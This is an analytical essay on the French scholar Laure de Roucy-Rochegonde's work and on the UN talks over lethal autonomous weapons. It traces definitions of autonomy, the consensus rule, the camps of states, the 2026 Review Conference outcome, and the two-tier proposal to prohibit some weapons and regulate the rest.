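# Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on the UN talks over lethal autonomous weapons

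## The author, the Geneva talks and the weapons under discussion

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde is a French political scientist who directs the Center for Geopolitics of Technology at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) in Paris. Much of her work concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS; in French, SALA), popularly called "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. States have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW; in French, CCAC), but have not yet agreed on an exact definition.

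International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The legal worry behind the talks is that nobody has settled how many of these tasks an army may hand to a machine, or to what extent.

### Career and main writings

Roucy-Rochegonde joined Ifri in 2019. According to Ifri's profile *Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde*, she became a researcher in its Center for Security Studies in March 2020 and took up her present post as director in February 2024. In May 2022 she was still a doctoral student at CERI, the centre for international research that Sciences Po runs with the French research agency CNRS. She has since completed her doctorate in political science and remains at CERI as an associate researcher. She also teaches the ethics of war and arms control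 at Sciences Po and at Panthéon-Assas University. Until about 2023 she signed her work "Laure de Rochegonde".

In her January 2020 paper, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War*, de Rochegonde (2020) asked whether killer robots are compatible with international humanitarian law. She began with a promise that Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, made in April 2019: "Terminator will not parade on July 14". Parly meant that France would not develop such weapons. The paper's definition of them comes from the US Department of Defense, and de Rochegonde added that they did not exist yet.

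*Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022), which followed two years later, had a more military readership. It examined what autonomy could do for the French forces, under a research contract that the staffs of the three armed services oversee. De Rochegonde advised France to become the best "fast follower" behind the United States, China and Russia. She also complained that the ethical and political debate was drifting away from the technical one, and warned that diplomats and politicians who did not understand the technology might hold back innovation. As an example of politics reaching into research, she cited the 2019 agreement on the European Defence Fund, which ruled out money for autonomous weapons. These views don't make her an opponent of regulation, and the study also lists doubts about whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law, the right to life and human dignity, but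 its recommendations are about acquiring the technology.

De Roucy-Rochegonde's emphasis changed in 2024. In *From Ukraine to Gaza*, an article in Ifri's journal *Politique étrangère*, she and her colleague Amélie Férey reported that AI had cut the time operators have for a firing decision to a few seconds, and called for strict regulation of military AI (Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2024). In her 342-page book *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, she widened the inquiry from the law of war to the effects of these weapons on the people who use them, the adversaries who face them, and relations between states and between a state and its citizens (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2024).

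The most recent of these works, *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (De Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026), appeared in September 2026, again in *Politique étrangère*. It takes up the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's distinction between the forms of war, which change, and its nature, which stays the same. She argues that AI does change the nature of war because it changes the humans who wage it: their judgment weakens as their power grows. The article does not discuss the Geneva talks, but it bears on what "human control" could mean in any resulting rule.

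### The convention and the talks

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework treaty, so its main text holds general provisions, such as how states join and amend it, while separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state has to accept at least two protocols when it joins, and only those it accepts bind it. The parties could therefore deal with autonomous weapons by adding a sixth protocol, without rewriting the convention.

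The talks began cautiously, with an informal meeting of experts that the parties authorised in 2013. France, which had pushed for the meeting, presided over it in May 2014. Jeangène-Vilmer (2016), in *Diplomatie des armes autonomes*, recorded that attendance grew from 87 states that year to 90 in 2015 and 95 in April 2016. The 2016 meeting unanimously recommended a formal body, and that December the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is open to every party to the convention. The chronology below draws mainly on Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the group's mandates and reports.

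| Date | Step in the talks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Meeting of the CCW parties | Mandate for an informal meeting of experts |
| 2014–2016 | Three informal meetings | Recommendation to create a formal group |
| December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference | Creation of the GGE |
| 2017–2019 | First GGE sessions | Agreement that humanitarian law applies fully; a set of guiding principles |
| 2020–2021 | GGE under a mandate to agree on recommendations | No consensus on a substantive report |
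| 2022 | GGE, renewed by the Sixth Review Conference | A brief report, mostly on state responsibility |
| 2023 | Two GGE sessions | A report calling for limits on targets, duration and scope of operations |
| 2024–2025 | GGE under a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument | Successive versions of a "rolling text" |
| 2026 | Further work ahead of the Seventh Review Conference in November | Decision on what follows left to the conference |

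The wording of the mandates tightened over the decade. In 2013 the task was to "discuss" questions. By November 2019 it was to explore and agree on recommendations, and in 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could work on language that might go into a treaty, but it had no negotiating mandate, which is a decision by the parties to authorise talks on the text of an agreement. Because the nature of the instrument was left open, the same elements could have ended up in a political declaration, which is not legally binding.

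The policy options changed much less. In 2018 the group listed four: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies to humans working with machines, and no new legal measures. According to Digital Watch, the group repeated the list in 2019 and close variants appeared in the following years, with a treaty and no new legal measures both still among the options in 2022.

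The talks did gradually produce shared language. It was collected in the rolling text, a draft of possible elements that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised after each round. By November 2024 the draft contained a description of the weapons, a ban on using them without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and duties for states throughout a weapon's life cycle, starting before its first use. This wording was provisional, and states that agree on a phrase like "context-appropriate" can still disagree considerably about what it requires.

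### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Autonomy is harder to identify than the short definition suggests. In robotics, de Rochegonde explains, autonomy is the capacity to decide how and when to carry out a task, without human supervision and in a changing environment. An automated system reacts in a fixed way that engineers have programmed for a specific context. In her example, a machine that can travel from one point to another by itself is automated. It is autonomous only if it can also get round an obstacle and find its way again, or even choose a new route. Both kinds of machine run on ordinary computer programming and follow a specification, so she treats the difference as one of degree. An autonomous machine does not have to learn as it operates. In 2022 she reported that specialists considered deep learning during a mission too uncertain for the critical functions of a weapon.

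Military writers also sort weapons by the position of the human in relation to the decision to fire, which they call the loop:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only when a person decides that it should. A remotely piloted drone is the usual case.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system acts alone while a person watches and can take back control at any moment.
- With the human *out* of the loop, nobody keeps any control once the system is running.

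De Rochegonde reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons with the human out of the loop. She calls the rest heteronomous, meaning that something outside the machine governs it. She also reproduces a finer, six-level scale by the French researcher Thierry Berthier, whose top three levels differ mainly at the moment of firing. At level 3, the system proposes a target and waits for permission. At level 4, it picks the target and fires, but a supervisor can switch it off. At level 5, the only way to stop it is to destroy it.

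Press accounts often blur these positions. When the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in November 2020, media around the world blamed an Israeli killer robot. It turned out that a human operator had fired a machine gun by remote control, so there was a human in the loop. AI corrected the aim for the delay in the images, the speed of the car and the recoil.

The obstacle test and the loop test can give different results, and the 2022 study does not fully reconcile them. A drone that replans its route around a hill but needs human permission for every shot passes the obstacle test and fails the loop test. French doctrine handles this by rating each function separately (navigation, observation, aiming, the decision to fire). This seems the better approach because the legal concern is about attacking people and has very little to do with steering.

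De Rochegonde's usage in her 2020 paper differs more from the American definition. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation, including systems with a human on the loop. South Korea has placed a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, on its border with the North. According to de Rochegonde, it can spot targets and decide to open fire, though nobody has ever used it that way. She classes it as highly automated because it cannot move or adapt to new surroundings. Under the American definition, a gun in that mode would count as autonomous whether or not it could move. So would a weapon that picks one target over another within a group that commanders have chosen and approved, an arrangement that French officers told her would become normal practice. Her 2022 statement that "fully autonomous" weapons did not exist, and would not in the near future,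 is much easier to defend on her narrow definition than on the Pentagon's broad one.

Diplomats ran into the same trouble. At the 2016 meeting, Jeangène-Vilmer reports, some delegations wanted a definition before any further discussion, while others suspected that this was a way of blocking the talks. China held that "first, we must know what autonomy means", while Canada saw no use in debating the word out of context. The meeting settled on a provisional working definition. Brazil pointed out that earlier bans had dealt with weapons whose effects everyone knew from decades of use, whereas autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers is a partial counterexample, since the parties adopted it in 1995, before armies widely used such lasers. But a blinding laser is a device with one obvious effect, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

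The loop terms also describe only who formally makes the decision, and by 2026 de Roucy-Rochegonde had come to doubt how much control that role gives. Operators have less time and more data. They know what kinds of intelligence go into a recommendation, such as satellite images or intercepted calls, but not which items led the system to pick a given target. People in that situation tend to trust the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. The human in the loop may then have only a veto. Her main evidence is Lavender, an Israeli targeting program that, according to journalists' investigations, left operators a few dozen seconds to approve each target.

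She also cites the bombing of a primary school in Minab, which killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls, on the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026. This case supports her point less directly than the Lavender reports, which concern how much time a person had to think. Amnesty International attributed the strike to outdated intelligence that no AI program had flagged as outdated, and old intelligence can also mislead planners who don't use AI.

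Her 2026 article also mentions a case with apparently no human in or on the loop. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. As a manufacturer, he has an interest in how capable the drones appear. If his account is accurate, this kind of weapon killed people about two years after she described it, in May 2022, as neither desired nor possible.

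## The consensus rule and the split between states

Whether or not Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the 128 parties to the CCW can respond to weapons of this kind only if none of them objects, because they take all their decisions by consensus. A state with doubts can let a decision pass by staying silent, but any single state can block it by objecting.

The summary of de Roucy-Rochegonde's 2022 study does not mention the consensus rule, and no other statement by her about it has been found. How the rule works is fairly clear from the record of the talks.

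### From proposal to decision

A proposal for a new protocol has to get through roughly five steps:

1. The GGE discusses a draft by its chair and adopts a report by consensus.
2. A diplomat in charge of one of the conference's committees drafts a decision and sounds out the delegations in private.
3. The conference opens and adopts its agenda, rules of procedure and programme of work, again by consensus.
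4. Delegations bargain over the draft decision and adopt it by consensus as part of the conference's final report.
5. If the decision is a mandate, the GGE works out a text by consensus, and a later meeting of the parties decides, also by consensus, whether to make it a protocol.

One objection is enough to halt the process at every step except the second, where there is nothing yet to adopt.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state can go back on a paragraph it accepted months earlier because it dislikes a different one. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that the text would not be binding, but it still needed every state's consent. On 4 September, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that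 resistance from the United States and Russia had put an agreement in doubt. The group did adopt its report that day, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the chair's later presentation, but the text may have been weakened to secure agreement. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technologies, said the United States and Russia had watered down a text in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

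The consensus rule gives most of the bargaining power to the states with the least to lose if the talks fail. A state that is satisfied with existing law loses nothing if a meeting ends without a decision, while states that want a treaty lose the draft and, when a mandate is about to expire, possibly the talks themselves. Both sides know this while the draft is circulating, so supporters of a treaty tend to give up the contested parts before anyone has to object formally.

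Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, a paper for the Brussels peace research institute GRIP, recounts that at the GGE's July 2022 session, for example, the chair's draft report contained both prohibitions and regulations. Russia worked to remove its substance. On the last day the delegations accepted, by consensus and without any veto, a version that neither identified any type of weapon to ban nor set rules for using the rest.

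A dispute over procedure can do as much damage as one over substance. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) points out that many international bodies settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW cannot. Løvold, who follows the talks in a newsletter, also quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW used to be an aspiration and has gradually become a requirement. This gives any state "disproportionate leverage", she argues, because it can withhold agreement.

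The main argument for the rule is that it keeps the leading military powers in the talks. Limits on autonomous weapons matter most for the states that can build them, and those states would probably stay away from a forum that could outvote them. Even Bannenberg, who wanted supporters to leave the CCW, conceded that a treaty made elsewhere would most likely attract fewer states. He also credited the CCW with helping a large group of governments reach similar views on what the rules should say.

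A weak point in this defence is that a protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let one pass and stay out of it. The consensus rule protects objectors from obligations they don't want, but it also lets them stop other states from taking on those obligations under the same convention. Still, a protocol without Russia and the United States would have much the same gap in membership as a treaty made outside the convention.

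The convention offers a partial way around the consensus rule. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, an August 2026 brief from the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), points to Article 8. Any state or group of states can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference open to every state must follow. By the campaign's count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, one more than Article 8 requires. But they may not be willing to do so without the United States and Russia, and the brief doesn't explain how such a conference would make decisions.

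### The camps and their reasons

Bannenberg sorted the states into three groups based on the GGE's August 2021 session. Brazil and Costa Rica were among those calling for new law. Germany and France accepted that regulation was necessary to preserve human control but did not want it to be legally binding. The United States, Russia, India and the United Kingdom were hostile to the whole approach. The groups were still recognisable in 2026, though some states had changed position.

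Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the treaty camp in 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, they wanted to open negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Campaigners add that autonomous systems can behave unpredictably and make fatal errors. Another argument is that the weapons will be much harder to regulate once they are commonplace. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

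The size of this camp depends on what one counts. Bannenberg put the number of states calling for a binding instrument at 70 or more in 2022. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots put it at 130 worldwide, not only among CCW parties. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign announced a separate count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its membership. The figure comes from an advocate, but Swissinfo also reported that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of binding negotiations, in an article excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

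The middle camp would negotiate first and settle the legal form later. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany had proposed talks on an instrument that might or might not be binding. According to Politico's reporting, summarised in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Leaving the legal form open gives reluctant states a reason to keep negotiating, but it also lets them work on a text for years without committing to obey it.

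Accounts of Britain's position differ. Coyle grouped it with France and Germany, but two EU diplomats told Politico that it had resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Both could be right, since a government can agree to leave the legal form open while hoping the result won't be binding.

### Whether existing law is enough

The resisting states say that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States argues that international law provides a framework for governing warfare and that it would be better to add guidelines than binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. The GGE had agreed by 2019 that humanitarian law applies, and neither side denies it. They disagree about whether its general principles are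 clear enough for an army to know what it may do with a machine that chooses its own targets.

In her 2020 paper, de Roucy-Rochegonde treated the weapons' compatibility with this law as an open question. In her 2022 study, she reported more specific doubts about whether the weapons could respect distinction, proportionality and precaution, the three principles on which the resisters' case depends. She also described a "black box" problem, meaning that it is very difficult to understand how certain algorithms reach their decisions. An officer who can't tell why a system picks one target over another will struggle to take precautions against its mistakes.

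De Roucy-Rochegonde's doubts do not establish that the weapons are unlawful. States that oppose new rules can reply that existing law already forbids an army to use a weapon in a village if it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. This reply works well for clear cases, but less well when governments disagree about what a machine can do, because each can then follow its own reading of proportionality and call the result lawful. New rules would give them a common reading, so on this point her doubts fit the Red Cross's position better than the American one. They do not settle whether the rules must be binding, because the non-binding guidelines that the United States prefers could also supply a common reading.

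### The arms race

Military competition is a less principled reason to resist. In her 2022 study, de Rochegonde described a full-blown race for autonomous weapons taking shape despite campaigns for a moratorium. The United States and China dominated it, largely because advances in their big civilian technology industries can feed into military uses. Russia followed closely, with many projects that it was willing to test in theatres of operations. She based this on the three countries' research spending, public statements and presentations of new systems, and warned that the many announcements and prototypes concealed serious technical obstacles.

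The study's summary does not attribute these countries' behavior in Geneva to the race, but press reports connect the two more directly. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as reluctant to accept constraints. ABC News also reports that top developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions. American policy was consistent with this in October 2026, when the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the Review Conference.

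The explanation fits some countries better than others. De Rochegonde describes China as one of the two leaders, but neither the EU diplomats who spoke to Politico nor Bannenberg named it among the states holding up a treaty. Their lists were not exhaustive, so this is weak evidence that a country's place in the race does not determine its position in the talks. The diplomats named Japan, South Korea and Turkey as resisting, though none is among the study's three front-runners.

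The study advised France to become a "fast follower", by which de Roucy-Rochegonde meant the country quickest and most effective at building autonomous functions into its weapons after the three "champions". The aim was to avoid falling behind strategically, technologically and industrially. She called for closer ties with universities and private firms, updated doctrine and training, more trust in the machines among soldiers and the public, and a real European industry. France already had relevant programmes for a future combat aircraft, a tank and a mine-clearing system. A government that follows a plan like this has its own reasons to be wary of binding limits, even if it never expects to lead. The same would be true of a fast follower in Seoul or Ankara, although the study addressed only France.

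### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026 and had five days to decide what should follow the GGE's expired mandate. Earlier in the autumn, the seven treaty states had called for twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a timetable a year slower than the one the seven states wanted.

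| Who | Proposal | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Seven treaty states | 25 days of negotiations, draft protocol in 2027 | Binding |
| Schialer (Peru), as committee chair | 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, draft protocol by 2028 | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations on an instrument | Left open |
| United States | Five more years of talks | Non-binding |
| Russia | No public position beforehand; earlier resistance to a binding agreement | – |
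| *Outcome, 21 November* | *Two years to "elaborate" an instrument, with a report in 2028* | *Not settled* |

Russia first raised procedural objections. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols, which cover mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. According to Løvold, Russia would agree to proceed only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted a guarantee that the slot would end if any party complained of a breach.

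These conditions would have affected every observer, including campaign groups, but their target was the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to them, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty.

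On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Formal negotiations never began that week. According to Politico's account in Stanciuc, the delegations talked informally to get around the veto, and Russia kept the observers out, including the EU. All 27 EU members are parties and could still speak for themselves, but the Red Cross and the campaigners had no comparable representation.

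The treaty camp gave way in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. This is a clear example of the bargaining problem described earlier. The camp with the most states made the late concessions because it had the most to lose if the talks ended without an agreement. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

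The last dispute was over the word "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told AFP that some countries had objected to it and had settled on "elaborate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, names Russia as the state that refused "negotiate". The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts is to report back in 2028. Politico found no mention of a legally binding instrument in the decision.

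Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could be seen less favourably. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The officials are right that drafting is a step forward, because the GGE's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But as the campaigners say, the decision doesn't oblige anyone to make the result a treaty.

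### The precedent of 2021

The Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, ended similarly. Most states were willing to go further, but the conference adopted no negotiating mandate and only extended the GGE's work by a year. Bannenberg mainly blamed the United States and Russia, accusing them of using the consensus rule as a veto. He also cited Richard Moyes and Uldduz Sohrabi of the British organisation Article 36, who complained of geopolitical posturing that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Russia's quarrel with the EU in 2026 fits that description.

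The 2021 decision, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022), already used the disputed verb "elaborate" when it told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Two years later the task became to "formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (UNODA, 2025). In 2026 the parties went back to "elaborate", but the object was now "an instrument". The group's task has become more definite each time, while the states' commitment to turn the result into law has hardly changed.

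Russia removed the substance of the chair's draft at the July 2022 session, which took place under the 2021 mandate. The new mandate keeps the phrase "by consensus", so Russia and the United States can do the same during the drafting. If a text survives until 2028, either state can still block its adoption as a protocol.

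## Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

In November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument that has, in Løvold's words, "no clear content". But its drafters can draw on a set of elements that the GGE adopted by consensus in September. These roughly follow the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended this approach to governments in May 2021. France and Germany were among seven European states that proposed their own version to the GGE in July 2022. By September 2026 Switzerland was judging the draft report by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to a United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

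### What each tier contains

The ICRC's *Une opportunité unique de prévenir la mise au point d'armes autonomes inacceptables*, a leaflet from August 2026, gives the shortest account of this two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, notably unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. States could have all other autonomous weapons, which fall in the second tier, but would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which an army may use them.

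The limits exist because the user of an autonomous weapon generally doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A hypothetical drone might be allowed to attack only tanks, at most twice, over twenty minutes, in a valley that civilians have left. Its commander couldn't say in advance which tank it would strike, but could still judge what might go wrong.

The GGE on LAWS set out the regulated tier in some detail in its rolling text of December 2025. States should:

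- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself;
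- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Before deployment, states should also review the weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and counter automation bias.

The first tier of the December text is much thinner. It prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits attacks on civilians, and any use whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. All of this is already illegal, so a state that accepted the whole tier would not have to give up any weapon it could lawfully use today. The clause on anticipating and limiting effects is still useful, because it clarifies for armies what the old ban on indiscriminate attacks means for a machine that picks its own targets.

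### The French and Red Cross versions

France distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it calls SALA, from lethal weapons that integrate some autonomy, which it calls SALIA. SALA is also the usual French term for lethal autonomous weapons in general. As de Rochegonde explained in her 2022 study, France's defence ethics committee concluded in April 2021 that using SALA would break the continuity of the chain of command and violate a constitutional principle on the control of armed force. The committee nevertheless wanted France to develop SALIA so that it could respond to a less scrupulous enemy.

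An army may let a SALIA carry out an attack, but only within safeguards on space, time, munitions and targets. The weapon must also remain subject to orders and counter-orders, and report back. These safeguards closely resemble those for the regulated tier in Geneva. Similarly, the 2022 proposal by the seven European states would have outlawed weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

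The Red Cross puts more weight on what the weapon attacks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two additions to the GGE's July draft. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military objective, but a civilian bus that has carried troops may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon finds it.

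The two versions therefore disagree about, for example, a gun that fires at anyone who approaches a base while an officer stands ready to switch it off. The French approach would regulate this gun, while the Red Cross would ban it. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects anti-personnel weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

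De Roucy-Rochegonde describes an argument against a categorical ban like this. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that a machine is acceptable if it errs no more often than humans do. The philosopher Bradley Strawser went further, arguing that armies may have a duty to use technology that complies with the law of war better than soldiers do. The ICRC answers that even the most technologically advanced of today's wars have brought mass destruction and no better results for civilians. This is a fair reply to promises of cleaner war, but it doesn't refute Arkin, whose test concerns particular machines in particular conditions. His test is weak in practice because someone has to measure the error rate in combat, where errors kill people.

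De Roucy-Rochegonde does not appear to have published a view on the two-tier approach itself. Her closest remark, from 2022, is that the distinction between the French categories lets France get round ethical obstacles by making SALA a "repoussoir" (a foil, or bogeyman) while it joins the technological race. She added that SALA were unlikely to be built by 2040. If that forecast was right, France gave up very little by promising not to build them.

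### From the rolling text to the September report

The requirement of human control weakened well before the final session. In November 2024, according to Digital Watch, the rolling text prohibited autonomous weapons that operated without human control. By December 2025, the wording was only that control "is needed" and that states "should ensure" it, which in effect moved the requirement from the first tier (prohibitions) to the second (regulations).

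In September 2025, delegations were still arguing about how to define the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025). The following March, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The American wording describes how an operator behaves, not what the operator can make the weapon do, so a careful officer acting in good faith may still be unable to stop a drone.

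Opponents of the word "control" objected that it does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, and Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

More text was deleted during the last session, from 31 August to 4 September. On the Thursday, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" would have weakened states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. France said it could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum and urged delegations not to weaken it further.

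The final changes diluted the text further and affected several passages that most delegations had supported. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes these changes to states including Russia and the United States.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December 2025) | "Control and human judgment", as the chair and Turkey described it |
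| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapons cannot comply with the law (December 2025) | Deleted |
| Targets | Military objects, within a defined perimeter (December 2025) | No limit to military objectives by nature (already gone in July) |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" (December 2025) | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" (December 2025) | Deleted |
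| Technical standards | Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability (July 2026) | Deleted |
| Design and development | Covered along with use (December 2025) | References deleted |

The first row may be the most important, though it looks like only a change of word order. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegations to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the phrase that the chair and Turkey used, "human" attaches only to "judgment", so the words "human control", which the United States had refused in March, no longer appear together. Human Rights Watch still reads the report as affirming human control, but a government that disagrees can cite the grammar of the phrase.

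Delegations also argued about the definition until the last evening. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that it depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. He then said that a "specific group of targets" means, for example, a particular enemy formation that soldiers pick out themselves. If they give the system only a class of targets, such as tanks, and it selects which objects to attack, the weapon is within the definition. A weapon sent against a formation its operators have chosen could therefore fall outside it. French officers told de Roucy-Rochegonde that something close to this would become normal practice.

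States agreed on the wording but not on what it requires. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not mean constant, direct control. It also said that "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has. Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned the same meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which the text would permit on Russia's reading.

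### How the author's view of autonomy changed

In 2022 de Rochegonde argued that disputes over the word "autonomy" were holding back the development, classification and regulation of these weapons. The record only partly supports this. The GGE spent years on the definition, but in its December text it avoided the problem by listing functions instead of defining autonomy. A system counts if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. Even with a workable definition, delegations could still disagree just as strongly over "control".

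Her forecast that fully autonomous weapons would not exist in the near future has held up less well. The study was not entirely consistent on this, since its summary also warned that lethal autonomous weapons "could soon arrive on the battlefield". In her 2026 article, de Roucy-Rochegonde cites Kokhanovskyy's account, reported in *New Scientist*, of such weapons killing Russian soldiers, but she does not say whether this changes her earlier view. She also describes Pendragon, a French army project due to field about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones from summer 2027, as capable of missions "en totale autonomie" (in full autonomy). That need not include the decision to fire, but the phrase is surprising for an army that had treated full autonomy as something to fear.

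The larger change is that she trusts human control less. In 2022 she wrote that every function of an autonomous system follows a precise specification, which prevents a loss of control, and that no military leader would accept losing command of the machine. In 2026 she wrote that soldiers act through systems whose workings and reasoning they do not fully control. This is partly because the 2022 study dealt mainly with weapons, while the 2026 article also covers software that recommends targets. But the study had already described the "black box" problem and warned against excessive trust in machines, and by 2026 these dangers had become central to her argument.

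### Residual control

In 2026, de Roucy-Rochegonde used the term "contrôle résiduel" (residual control) for the control that the human in the loop retains despite haste, opaque recommendations and automation bias. She argues that armies will find the time pressure hard to resist, because a commander who slows down to consult a human may lose to an enemy who doesn't.

She adds a longer-term effect called cognitive offloading, in which people lose abilities that they hand over to machines. Her example is satellite navigation. People who use it regularly rely less on the brain region responsible for spatial memory. She extends this from drivers to targeting officers, but the article cites no study of soldiers that supports doing so. The argument about time and trust does not depend on this extension.

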